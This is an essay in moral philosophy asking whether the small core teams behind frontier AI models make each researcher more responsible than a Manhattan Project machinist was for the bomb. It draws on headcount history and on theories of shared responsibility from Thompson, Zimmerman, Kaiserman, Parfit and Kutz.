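# Whether small frontier AI teams make each contributor more responsible

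## The claim and what "responsible" means in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and observers often say that the work depends on a few hundred researchers. The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Both efforts raise the old ethical question of how responsible each person is for the consequences of something many people made together.

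A machinist at one of the Manhattan Project's plants cut metal parts to a drawing. He was one of a great many workers, and his foreman could replace him. He may well not have known what the parts were for, because General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each worker to know little beyond his own job. A researcher who trains a frontier model helps choose the data and the training method, sees test results before the public does, and would be hard to replace with someone equally good. If both later said "I was only a small part of it", many people would accept that excuse from the machinist but doubt it from the researcher.

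### The argument in premises

The case for treating the two differently has four premises:

1. Few people drive frontier AI.
2. When fewer people produce a result, each of them has a larger part in it.
3. The skills of these people are scarce, so each person's choice to work, object or leave matters more.
4. These people know more about what they are building than most Manhattan Project workers knew.

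The conclusion is that a contributor to frontier AI bears more responsibility for the outcome than the machinist bore for the bomb, and is less able to call their part negligible.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The first is false if a fair count includes the people who make the chips, run the data centers and label the training data. Someone who accepts the small headcount can still reject the second by arguing that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves (philosophers call the assumption that it is the pie fallacy). Scarce skills matter less if a rival company would finish the same work a few months later. And a person may know exactly how to build a model without knowing what it will do once millions of people use it.

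Premises 1 and 2 work only as a pair, because a small headcount makes each person more responsible only if headcount affects responsibility. Having scarce skills and knowing what the work will produce would matter even in an enormous workforce. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had rare skills and knew what he was making, and the thousands of machinists elsewhere did not change that. So the contrast between an AI researcher and a Manhattan Project machinist may come partly from their kinds of job rather than the size of their projects, and the same contrast would appear within either project.

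### The problem of many hands

The machinist's plea is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, describes it as difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible, so missing records are not the only obstacle.

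Thompson rejected the two usual responses and preferred to ask about individuals. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as something they did, or failed to do, was a cause of it, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. One of the responses he rejected holds whoever is at the top of the hierarchy responsible. But a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, as Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, and the gesture often cuts short the search for the people who made the mistakes. The other holds only the organization responsible, so its members are either all equally to blame or all blameless, whatever each one did.

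Much of his work tests excuses against these criteria. The one closest to the machinist's is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, grants that this is true more often in organizations than in private life, because organizations can often replace one person with another. But he doesn't think it settles the matter, because each of the possible replacements could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore adopts a test from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act can count as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. The machinist's work passes this test if the bomb needed the part, even if a dozen men were waiting for his job.

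Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive who did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure is still responsible if the executive should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to cut corners. Officials who plead compulsion by saying "I had no choice" usually mean that all the available options were bad. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and a fair judge asks what else he could realistically have done.

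The problem of many hands does excuse individuals from responsibility for the whole. The damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed anything one person could reasonably answer for, and Thompson thinks it can exceed even the sum of what all the individuals did. But individuals can still be responsible under a narrower description. On a strict test, it may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", yet quite possible to name the people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Thompson wants to identify such people for a practical reason, since no one is likely to fix anything if everyone is responsible or no one is. In the introduction to *Restoring Responsibility*, the collection that reprints his essay, he counts blaming the organization or "the system" among the most common ways officials avoid responsibility,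 and directs attention to those who run the organization and those with the power to change it.

On Thompson's account, small headcount does little to support the claim about AI researchers. He treats causation only as a threshold, which a person either meets or does not. The degree of responsibility then depends on how much the person knew and how free the person was to act otherwise. If the machinist and the researcher both meet the threshold, the size of the workforce makes no further difference. The account gives more support to the premises about skill and knowledge. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel 1988), a review of the book in which Thompson revised his essay, lists several common intuitions that the book defends: people with more resources to act are more responsible than people with less, as are people with more knowledge or access, and those who fight a policy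 are less responsible than those who push it.

Dobel also retells the case of Abe Beame, the mayor of New York City during its fiscal crisis in the 1970s. Thompson did not really blame Beame for the steps he had to take as mayor to bring the crisis under control, but assigned him a great share of the blame for the accounting practices that had brought it on, because Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director. By the same reasoning, a researcher who resigns before a model's release would keep whatever responsibility she had already acquired.

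Thompson was writing about governments, and later about oil companies and banks. Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands* extends the problem to engineers, who often work jointly and may be responsible as a group for a bad result even though it is hard to assign some of that responsibility to each member. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility* applies it to AI and reaches a conclusion nearly opposite to the claim. An AI project needs several kinds of expertise, often reuses data that other people collected, and relies on outside models and cloud services. On this argument, it seems best to assign responsibility for how the system behaves to the project team or the organization.

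None of those reasons depends on the team being large. Twenty people with twenty specialties, working on borrowed data, would face the same difficulty, so keeping a team small does not remove the problem of many hands. But the Alan Turing Institute also lists tasks that individuals can answer for, including documenting where data came from, checking datasets and models before reusing them, and assessing risks thoroughly. These are narrow outcomes of the kind Thompson recommended looking for.

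A different worry is that AI systems behave in ways that no person chose, which might leave a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible for what the system does. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that this gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can be a responsible agent. If so, the researcher cannot excuse herself merely by saying that the model is a new kind of thing. She has to use the familiar excuses about causation, ignorance and compulsion.

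### Five things "responsible" can mean

Much of the disagreement about the researcher and the machinist could come from the word "responsible". The claim is about responsibility for an outcome, a relation between a person and a result that can justify blame, praise, apology or compensation. A cook who leaves oil on a high flame to take a phone call is responsible in this sense for the fire in the kitchen. A person can be more or less responsible for an outcome, and the outcome can be good, as when the same cook is responsible for an excellent dinner.

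Something can cause an outcome without being responsible for it in this sense. People may say that ice on a doorstep "was responsible" for a fall, but nobody holds the ice accountable. The same can be true of a person. A passenger whose sneeze startles the driver may help cause a collision without being responsible for it. When someone says that a few hundred researchers "are responsible for" modern AI, they may be making only the weaker claim that these people's work brought it about.

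A duty is another kind of responsibility, one that exists before anything has happened. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers in the pool even when nobody gets into difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such duties as prospective responsibility and responsibility for past outcomes as retrospective. An AI company might give one employee the duty to test a model for dangerous abilities. We would then know whom to ask about the tests, but not how far she is responsible for what the model later does.

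Blameworthiness is how much blame a person deserves. It depends on the person's duties as well as on their responsibility for the result, so showing that someone is more responsible doesn't show that they did wrong. A driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid a child is responsible for the dent, but most people would thank her. Similarly, someone who thinks the Manhattan Project was justified can hold Oppenheimer highly responsible for the bomb without blaming him at all, and someone who expects AI to do great good can take the same view of an AI researcher.

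Liability is what a person may have to pay or bear because of an outcome. Parents may pay for a window that their child broke while they were at work. Groups can also be liable in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* includes "group liability without fault" in its outline of the philosopher Joel Feinberg's taxonomy. Compensation usually has to add up to the victim's loss, so the number of people paying affects how much each one pays. Thompson explicitly declines to divide responsibility in the same way. He holds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation.

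### Causal, agential and epistemic dimensions

Responsibility for an outcome has three dimensions, and a person can score high on one and low on another. The causal dimension is how strongly the person's action is connected to the outcome. The agential dimension is how far the person acted freely and in response to reasons. The epistemic dimension is what the person foresaw or should have foreseen.

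These line up closely with Thompson's questions about cause, compulsion and ignorance. But here the causal connection can be stronger or weaker, while Thompson uses it only as a threshold. Philosophers disagree about whether causal contribution comes in degrees. The argument's second premise requires that it does, because "a larger part" means nothing here unless one person can contribute more to a result than another.

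The first two premises, about headcount, therefore bear only on the causal dimension, since being on a small team does not by itself make a person act more freely or foresee more. Scarce skills also bear on the causal dimension, because the absence of a hard-to-replace person is more likely to change what happens. They may bear on the agential dimension too, because an employee whom other firms want to hire risks less by refusing an instruction. Knowledge of what one is building belongs to the epistemic dimension.

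Freedom is the one dimension of responsibility that none of the argument's four premises directly covers, so the case for thinking the researcher freer than the machinist has to rest on her job prospects elsewhere. Yet a difference in freedom could by itself make one person less responsible than another. A researcher who understood every risk, and whose work was indispensable, would still be less responsible if she had acted under a serious threat.

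### Responsibility borne, felt and assigned

A person's actual responsibility can differ from the responsibility they feel and from the responsibility others assign to them. A driver who could not have stopped in time may feel responsible for an accident for the rest of his life, even though the police and the victim's family assign him none. A manager who ignored three warnings may feel no responsibility for what followed, while colleagues blame the newest recruit.

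The three are less likely to occur together in large organizations. Thompson writes that when many people are involved, those who may bear some responsibility for a harm are less likely to see that they do, and others are less likely to hold them responsible. His example is the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Its 567-page report described the government's failures in detail, but the commissioners wrote that their aim had "not been to assign individual blame", and they did not judge any of the individuals who had made the key decisions. If some of those officials were responsible for particular mistakes, they remained responsible even though the commission did not blame them.

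Responsibility in each of the three senses can be concentrated in a few people or spread over many, and it can change in one sense without changing in the others. Journalists may credit a model to two or three famous researchers, which concentrates the responsibility that the public assigns without changing anyone's causal contribution. Members of a small team may feel much more responsible for a decision than members of a large one would. The claim about frontier AI concerns the responsibility that people have. The readiness to excuse the machinist but not the researcher concerns the responsibility that people assign, and it would be poor evidence for the claim if headcount sways such judgments regardless of what each person did, knew and could have refused.

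## Who to count: the Manhattan Project and a frontier AI model

The premise that few people drive frontier AI rests on comparing headcounts of different groups. The Manhattan Project's figure of nearly 130,000 is its peak employment, which includes carpenters and cafeteria workers as well as physicists. The figure of a few hundred for frontier AI includes only key researchers. The Manhattan Project's figure would be far smaller if it included only key researchers, and the AI figure would be far larger if it included everyone employed on frontier AI.

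### The Manhattan Project's workforce

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 active employees at its peak in June 1944, according to a postwar personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013). He considers this figure a somewhat misleading count of how many people it took to make the bomb, because workers came and went throughout. The project's contractors made about 610,000 hires up to December 1946, and more than 560,000 workers had left by then.

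Wellerstein had no exact figure for hires up to August 1945, when the United States dropped the bombs, so he estimated one. He assumed the project had to replace about 17% of its workers every month, a rate that roughly reproduced the known total, and subtracted those hired later. That left about 485,000 people, or roughly one in 250 Americans.

Official totals probably differ because they use different end dates. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives "well over 600,000 people", close to the total number of hires through 1946. The agency's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives more than 500,000 over five years, closer to Wellerstein's wartime estimate.

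Both totals may overstate the number of individuals. Wellerstein accepts that some people may have been hired more than once. According to the personnel history of the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, many construction workers took jobs operating or maintaining the plants once their building work was done. A carpenter who changed employers in this way could count as two hires.

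Many workers also stayed only briefly. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, construction turnover averaged 20% a month, which at a steady rate means an average stay of about five months. Turnover among the people who operated the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was 6.6% a month, or an average stay of about 15 months. Counting months of work would avoid giving a laborer who quit after three weeks the same weight as an operator who stayed until the end of the war, as a count of hires does.

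The work shifted from construction to operations and research as the project went on. Construction employment peaked at about 90,000 workers in April 1944 and fell to 46,726 by the end of that year. By May 1945 the plants and laboratories employed 68,928 people in operations and research. Oak Ridge needed many more operators than Hanford.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, is barely visible on Wellerstein's employment chart. He puts it at "a couple thousand people at most". But the chart covers contractors' employees, and many of the people at Los Alamos were soldiers. The Army's Special Engineer Detachment assigned enlisted men with scientific training or technical skills to the project. By the time of the Hiroshima bombing, the Manhattan District had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical soldiers for its sites. About 1,800 members of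 the Detachment were at Los Alamos by then. They made up around half of the laboratory's personnel, so it had roughly 3,600 people, not counting construction crews.

The planners of the bomb's design laboratory also assumed at first that they could keep the whole site to 300 people, and they planned the housing and utilities for that number. Their estimate was too low by a factor of about twelve, and the site ran short of water and electric power as it grew.

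### Where the money went, and who is missing

Spending was even more lopsided than headcount. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending by site through the end of 1945. Oak Ridge accounted for 63% and Hanford for 21%. Special operating materials and the heavy water plants bring the total to just over 90%, nearly all of it spent on factories and materials for producing uranium and plutonium. The Oak Ridge figure includes a research laboratory that accounted for a little over 1% of all spending. Los Alamos accounted for about 4%.

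These percentages show where the project needed money and labor, but they are a poor guide to who mattered. Making a bomb required a design from Los Alamos as well as uranium or plutonium from the factories.

Even the large headcounts leave people out. The Manhattan District's peak figure of 120,000 covers employees of the construction contractors and of the supply, operating and research contractors whom it paid a fixed fee. It excludes workers at firms that sold goods to the project at a set price. The Brookings total for wartime spending excludes the Army Air Forces program that modified 46 B-29 bombers and trained the unit that dropped the bombs. A payroll that starts in 1942 also leaves out people whose scientific work came earlier. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, wrote the memorandum that set off the British bomb project. They had calculated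 that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235.

One reader who commented on Wellerstein's post wanted to include the people who supplied food, housing, transport and equipment. The reader suggested that, counted this way, perhaps 10% of the American workforce was helping to make the bomb at the start of 1945. The reader gave no count to support this, and Wellerstein's figure for total project employment is about 0.9% of the labor force. But if we include everyone whose work the project needed, it is hard to say why we should leave out these suppliers.

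### What the machinists did

Machinists shaped parts on machines such as lathes and mills, and toolmakers made the molds, fixtures and cutting tools that other workers used. In a large plant they might make many copies of one part, but in a research laboratory their work was often closer to collaboration with the scientists.

The physicist Ernie Wollan moved to Oak Ridge in 1944, hoping to use a crystal to select neutrons of particular wavelengths from a reactor's beam. The laboratory's shop helped him modify an X-ray instrument and make a sample holder and a cadmium collimator to narrow the beam. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) says the experiment would have been impossible without skilled welders and machinists. The experiment was not part of the work on the bomb, but it shows how much a physicist could depend on the shop.

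Los Alamos also needed machinists, because the plutonium bomb's design called for metal parts that fitted inside one another, including an aluminum layer, a uranium tamper that helped hold the core together, and an outer case of aluminum alloy. Late in 1944 the laboratory needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers. Both trades were scarce, but special recruiting teams found the workers within a month. Some members of the Special Engineer Detachment also worked as machinists, but most of those at Los Alamos were mechanical, electrical or chemical engineers, so the Detachment's total of 1,800 men there cannot be used as a count of machinists.

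This makes the machinist less useful as a symbol of the huge workforce. He was one of about 125,000 people if we count the whole project at its peak, but he may have been one of a few hundred if we count only people doing his job at Los Alamos, the same number that supposedly sets the AI researcher apart.

### The people behind a frontier model

A frontier model also has a small group at its center and a much larger one around it. The core team makes the main research and engineering decisions. Other employees of the company run the computing systems, test the model, build products on it, and handle its legal and commercial affairs. Outside the company, data labelers write example answers or rate the model's answers for use in training. Construction crews and electricians build data centers, technicians keep them running, chip makers supply the processors, and power companies supply the electricity.

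"A few hundred" could be a fair estimate of the core team, but it is too few to include everyone whose work the model needs, such as the people who make the chips, put up the buildings and generate the power. It may also differ from the size of the company's staff, many of whom may have little to do with any one model.

Companies often attach a list of contributors to the technical report on a new model. The length of that list is an unreliable measure of team size, because each company decides whom to credit. One company might name everyone who helped with any part of the model, including managers and lawyers, while another names only the people who trained it. Their lists could differ greatly in length even if the two teams were the same size.

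A list may also leave out labelers who work for an outside firm, the chip maker's engineers, and people who built an earlier model that the new one depends on. Unless the list records time, someone who spent two years on the model and someone who spent two weeks each get one line. The count of Manhattan Project hires also ignores how long each person worked. Some lists mark leads or core contributors, which comes closer to identifying the core team, but the company decides what those labels mean.

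So counting the names on a list would neither prove nor refute the claim that a few hundred people make the decisions. To test it, we would need to know who chose the training data, who settled the model's design, who decided how to use the available computing power, and who could stop a training run.

Some of those people may not work for the company. At Hanford, the first large reactor shut down soon after it started in September 1944, because a form of xenon produced inside it was absorbing neutrons. To keep running, it needed more fuel than the scientists' original design of 1,500 tubes could hold. George Graves, an engineer at the contractor DuPont, had already added 504 tubes, which the scientists had at first thought a waste of time and money. With all 2,004 tubes loaded, the reactor could reach the power it needed. A list of the bomb's important contributors that included only people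 at Los Alamos would leave out Graves, just as a list of one AI company's researchers could leave out an engineer at a chip maker whose decision made a training run possible.

### Choosing the boundary

No single boundary is right for every purpose. But anyone who wants to compare the two projects can choose one in a fixed order, before looking at which answer it gives:

1. Name the outcome. The people who made a bomb possible are not quite the same group as the people who dropped it on Hiroshima. For AI, the outcome might be that a model exists, that a company releases it, or that someone uses it to cause a particular harm.
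2. Fix the period and the unit. A peak payroll counts people at one moment, a total of hires counts everyone who came through, and months of work count how long they stayed.
3. State the rule for including people. It might be employment by the project, work that the outcome needed, or authority over the main decisions.
4. Apply the same rule to both projects, including to people who work for suppliers.
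5. Repeat the comparison with a narrower and a wider rule. If the conclusion holds under only one of them, the argument has to defend that rule.

The supply chain makes the fourth step difficult because a supplier usually has other customers. A chip factory may fill orders for several AI companies and for buyers outside frontier AI. The Manhattan District had the same problem when deciding which of its suppliers' workers to protect from the draft, because some suppliers also worked for other government agencies. The District therefore usually surveyed the plant in detail to find which men its contracts needed and for how long. An AI count could likewise include the workers needed for a model's chips, or a share of their time, instead of a chip maker's whole staff.

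The third step matters most for individual responsibility. If the rule is to count everyone whose work was necessary to the outcome, many machinists and labelers are included. If the rule is to count only people with authority over the main decisions, most of them are excluded, as are most of the 125,310 people on the Manhattan Project's payroll. Counting one project by necessity and the other by authority will produce a large contrast regardless of how the projects actually differed.

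### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison also has to match the jobs, so the table pairs roles that hold similar positions in each project. The Manhattan Project figures come from different dates and overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| Kind of work | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | Laborer or electrician at Hanford or Oak Ridge (about 90,000 construction workers in April 1944) | Data-center builder | A data center may serve many models and customers |
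| Repeated production work | Plant worker at Hanford or Oak Ridge (68,928 people in operations and research in May 1945) | Data labeler | A labeler's judgments can affect how the model behaves |
| Making and maintaining tools | Machinist or toolmaker (190 extra recruited for Los Alamos late in 1944) | Infrastructure engineer, who keeps the training systems working | The engineer often designs the tool as well as building it |
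| Directing research | Los Alamos group leader (in a laboratory of about 3,600) | Research lead | One worked for a government at war, the other usually works for a company |

A plant worker's contribution resembles a labeler's. Workers at Hanford cleaned uranium slugs, dipped them in molten metal, sealed them in cans and tested the welds. Most of the slugs failed at first, and the plant got only a handful of good ones a day. By June 1944 production had improved enough for the first reactor to start on schedule. The reactor didn't depend on any single slug, but it needed thousands of good ones. Similarly, one of a labeler's ratings hardly matters, but the quality of the whole set can matter a great deal.

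The usual comparison is between the machinist in the third row and the research lead in the fourth. They differ in both project and role, so we cannot tell which produces the difference. We can see the effect of the project by comparing people with similar jobs, such as the machinist and the infrastructure engineer. Comparing people within one project, such as the machinist and George Kistiakowsky, who headed the explosives division at Los Alamos, shows the effect of the role.

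The difference in size depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose that a frontier model has a core team of 300, a number chosen to fit "a few hundred" and not taken from any company's staff count. Wellerstein's estimate of everyone hired during the war is about 1,600 times as large, the peak payroll about 420 times, and the Los Alamos laboratory only 12 times. Planners first expected Los Alamos to have 300 people, the same number as the assumed AI team.

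The ratio of 420 is the product of two smaller ones:

125,310 / 300 = (125,310 / 3,600) × (3,600 / 300) ≈ 35 × 12

The factor of 35 compares the Manhattan Project's whole workforce with its own design laboratory, so only the factor of 12 compares the two projects. The calculation is rough because the payroll figure is from June 1944 and the laboratory figure is from the summer of 1945. Even 12 is probably too high for a comparison of core teams, since the 3,600 people at Los Alamos included technicians, machinists and others who did not make the main decisions.

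The result also depends on the guess about the AI team's size. If the core team had 1,000 people, the Manhattan Project's peak payroll would be about 125 times as large, and the Los Alamos staff less than four times as large.

The ratio also falls if we count more people on the AI side. If the whole AI workforce, including the core team of 300, were 35 times the size of the core team, it would be about 10,500 people, and the Manhattan Project's peak workforce would be 12 times as large. If the AI workforce were 100 times the size of the core team, the Manhattan Project's peak would be only about four times as large, and at about 420 times the two projects would be the same size. Which of these is closest to the truth depends on how many labelers, builders and chip workers one model needs, and we can't get that number from an AI company's own staff list.

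## Does a smaller team leave each member more responsible?

The argument about frontier AI works only if headcount affects responsibility. The simplest way it could is described by the equal-shares view, which holds that each outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, divided equally among everyone who helped produce it. Each of the 125,310 people on the Manhattan Project's peak payroll would then bear 1/125,310 of the responsibility for the bomb. Each member of an assumed AI core team of 300 would bear 1/300 of the responsibility for the model, or about 420 times as much.

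### The appeal of equal shares

The view fits the way people talk about responsibility. They speak of sharing it, apportioning it or shifting it onto someone else, as if it were a substance that could move between people. Similarly, some therapists ask a patient who feels strong guilt about a past event to draw a pie chart dividing responsibility among everyone who had a part in it, so that the patient can see how small their own share might be.

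Each person's share of compensation does roughly shrink as more people contribute to a harm, because the payments usually have to add up to the victim's loss. If three people owe a victim $30,000 between them, they might pay $10,000 each, and a fourth contributor would reduce each share to $7,500.

But that total is fixed only because the loss is fixed, and blame and apology have no such total. If three people beat someone up, a sincere apology from one does not leave the other two with less to apologize for. Even with compensation, the number of people involved need not determine how much each one owes. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, a defendant is usually liable for all of a loss or none of it. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that defendants should instead pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.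 Under his rule, someone who did most of the damage would owe most of the money, however many minor contributors there were.

Dividing responsibility equally would also mean that an AI company with a team of 300 could halve each member's share by hiring another 300 people to do work of little use. Yet what the original members did, knew or could have refused would be the same. Giving the newcomers smaller shares makes the effect smaller, but as long as the total is fixed, those shares still reduce everyone else's.

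### The pie fallacy

In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to the idea that responsibility for an outcome is a fixed total divided among the people involved. He accepted that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, but denied that the others' involvement makes any one of them less responsible. Kaiserman, who calls the idea the pie fallacy, developed the objection in 2021. Both hold that a person's degree of responsibility depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between the two.

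Other people can still affect those facts. If B secretly drugs A, and A injures someone in an uncontrollable outburst, A is not responsible for the injury because he had no control over what he did. B caused that loss of control, but a complete explanation of why A is not responsible need not mention B.

Kaiserman also rejects the idea that responsibility shifts to whoever set events in motion. Suppose a villain sends a runaway trolley toward ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, the villain's real target. Many philosophers would say that only the villain is responsible for the death. But the bystander acts for the same reason as he would if the trolley had broken loose by accident, with no villain to take over his responsibility. Kaiserman concludes that the bystander is responsible for the death in both cases, though he may well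 deserve praise for saving the ten. Similarly, a researcher who trains a model at her chief executive's request is no less responsible merely because the executive is fully responsible too.

A group's responsibility also doesn't have to be divided among its members. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank with its bow doors open, nearly two hundred people died. Prosecutors charged seven senior employees with manslaughter, but a judge dismissed the cases, partly because the company's poor internal communication made it hard to prove that the employees knew of earlier incidents. Some philosophers would give each member a share of the company's responsibility. Kaiserman would instead look for people who had earlier failed to fix the communication, and hold them responsible for what their own failures led to.

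### Three shootings

Three imaginary shootings show where Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree and disagree. In One Assassin, A shoots V and the bullet kills him. In Two Assassins, A and B shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In Two Assassins (Hardy Victim), they again fire together, but V is unusually tough and it takes both bullets to kill him. Neither gunman knows this. A acts just as freely in every case and expects the same result, so any difference in his responsibility must come from the causal connection between his shot and the death.

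Both philosophers think that A is as responsible in Two Assassins as in One Assassin, because his bullet was enough to kill V with or without B. If there were a fixed amount of responsibility for the death, adding B would have to reduce A's share. Someone who believes the amount is fixed could say that each gunman is only half responsible, but would then have to accept that a killer can halve his responsibility by getting someone else to shoot the victim too.

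Zimmerman thinks A is just as responsible in Hardy Victim. Any shot needs other conditions to kill, such as no wall in the way and no bulletproof vest on the victim. In Hardy Victim, one of those conditions is another person's shot, and Zimmerman sees no reason why that should matter. He also denies that causal contribution comes in degrees, so on his view A cannot have contributed less.

Kaiserman finds A less responsible in Hardy Victim because it took both bullets to kill the victim, so A's shot only contributed to causing the death. B's shot counts as a cause, unlike the absence of a wall, which is a background condition we take for granted when asking who is responsible. A's responsibility would be reduced just as much if the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by accident, yet nobody would then bear the rest, so responsibility is still not a fixed total divided among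 people. A may also deserve as much blame as a lone killer, since he presumably believed that his own bullet would be enough.

Not everyone will share Kaiserman's ranking. A could have saved V by not firing in Hardy Victim, but not in Two Assassins, so a measure based on how close an act came to being decisive would rank the two cases in the opposite order.

### A model that no one could build alone

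If nobody could have built a particular frontier model alone, its makers resemble the gunmen in Hardy Victim. On Zimmerman's view, a researcher in a team of 300 is as responsible for the model as she would be in a team of 3 or 30,000, provided that her work was a cause of it and that she acted as freely and foresaw as much. The machinist's responsibility for the bomb is likewise unaffected by the size of the team.

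On Kaiserman's view, team size affects each member's responsibility only by changing how much that person contributes causally. In *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), Kaiserman argues that people who freely and culpably contribute to causing a harm are partially responsible for it, and that how responsible they are depends on how much they contributed. When several people jointly cause a result, a larger contribution from one means a smaller contribution from the others. The average contribution therefore tends to be larger when fewer people cause the same result.

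This supports part of the premise that fewer people means more responsibility each, but we can learn little about any one person from an average. A project can grow enormously without making its leaders' contributions any smaller. Suppose that ten leads on a hypothetical model contribute 60% of what it takes to produce it, and 290 others contribute the remaining 40%, with equal contributions within each group. Each lead contributes 6%, and each of the others about 0.14%. If the remaining 40% had instead taken 100,000 people, each of them would contribute only 0.0004%, but each lead would still contribute 6%.

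The result also depends on what counts as a cause and what as background. Kaiserman thinks we tend to treat whatever is normal as background, where "normal" can mean what usually happens, what works as designed or what the rules permit. A power station that supplies a data center as usual might then count as background, but so might a machinist's routine work at a wartime factory.

What a model does often depends on its users too. Kaiserman imagines a man who plants a bomb outside a victim's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. Another enemy of the victim walks by and relights it. The man who planted the bomb seems much less responsible than if his own flame had reached the bomb, but he would also seem less responsible if lightning had relit the fuse. So he is less responsible because his act was not sufficient in the circumstances, not because someone else is available to blame.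 By the same reasoning, a researcher may be less responsible for a crime that someone commits with her model than for the model's existence, and this would be as true in a team of 30 as in a team of 3,000.

### Parfit's miners

Dividing outcomes into shares is also a bad guide to what to do. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) criticizes the "share-of-the-total view", on which each person who helps produce a benefit produces their share of it.

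In his First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. Four volunteers are ready to go, and a fifth must decide whether to join them or save ten people elsewhere by herself. If she joins, her share is 100 ÷ 5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten, so on this view she should join. But the other four would have saved all the miners without her, so her joining saves no one and the ten people elsewhere die.

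The view avoids this result if we subtract from her share whatever she takes from the others' shares. Without her, each of the four would save 25 miners. With her, each saves 20, so she reduces their combined share by 4 × 5 = 20. Her contribution is 20 − 20 = 0, and she should save the ten.

This repair fails in the Second Rescue Mission, where a hundred miners will die unless all four of the people who can help do so. One of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the rescue is 25 lives, and his joining doesn't reduce the others' shares, so the revised view implies that he should save the fifty and let the hundred miners die. To get the right answer, we must also count whatever he makes possible for the others.

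| How to count the volunteer's contribution | First mission (10 lives elsewhere) | Second mission (50 lives elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 20, so join | 25, so leave |
| Share, minus losses to others' shares | 20 − 20 = 0, so leave | 25 − 0 = 25, so leave |
| Share, minus losses and plus gains to others' shares | 20 − 20 + 0 = 0, so leave | 25 − 0 + 75 = 100, so join |

Only the last method gives the right answer in both missions, and it no longer divides the lives saved among the rescuers. Each of the four rescuers in the second mission counts as saving all hundred miners, with the others' help. Parfit replaces the procedure with a simpler rule, which is to do whatever will result in people benefiting most.

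Under his rule, the number of people an AI team needs matters more than the number it has. If a model needs all 300 members of a team and no one can replace them, losing any one of them would prevent the model from being built. If 250 would have been enough, perhaps no single person's absence would prevent it. The same reasoning would apply to a workforce of 125,000, so each worker on a huge project with no one to spare could have more influence over the outcome than each member of a small team with several people too many.

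Parfit holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. He argues from a case in which X and Y shoot someone at the same time and either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes the outcome worse, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

Parfit then has to explain who belongs to the group. The victim would also have survived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did nothing to him. Parfit therefore chooses the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This works for X and Y, but he admits that it needs an addition for the Third Rescue Mission, where five people stand on a platform that needs four, because no single group of them is the smallest.

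The rule also gives an awkward result for the Manhattan Project. If one senior official could have prevented the bombing by refusing to authorize it, the smallest group might be that official alone, which would exclude everyone who built the bomb. Parfit was asking which acts are wrong, so we can't simply use his answer to determine how responsible each person is afterwards.

### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

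The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for the difference each person made. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), he observes that groups produce the most serious harms of modern life, and that their members rarely make a difference individually. If people are accountable only for the effects they produce themselves, nobody is accountable for what they do together. In a talk described in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, he traced the problem to the common-sense assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could control whether it happened.

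Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. He regards the raids as inhumane and strategically worthless. He also thinks the destruction would have happened even if any one of the airmen had not taken part, so each could truthfully say he had made no difference. Kutz still holds every one of them accountable for the firestorm.

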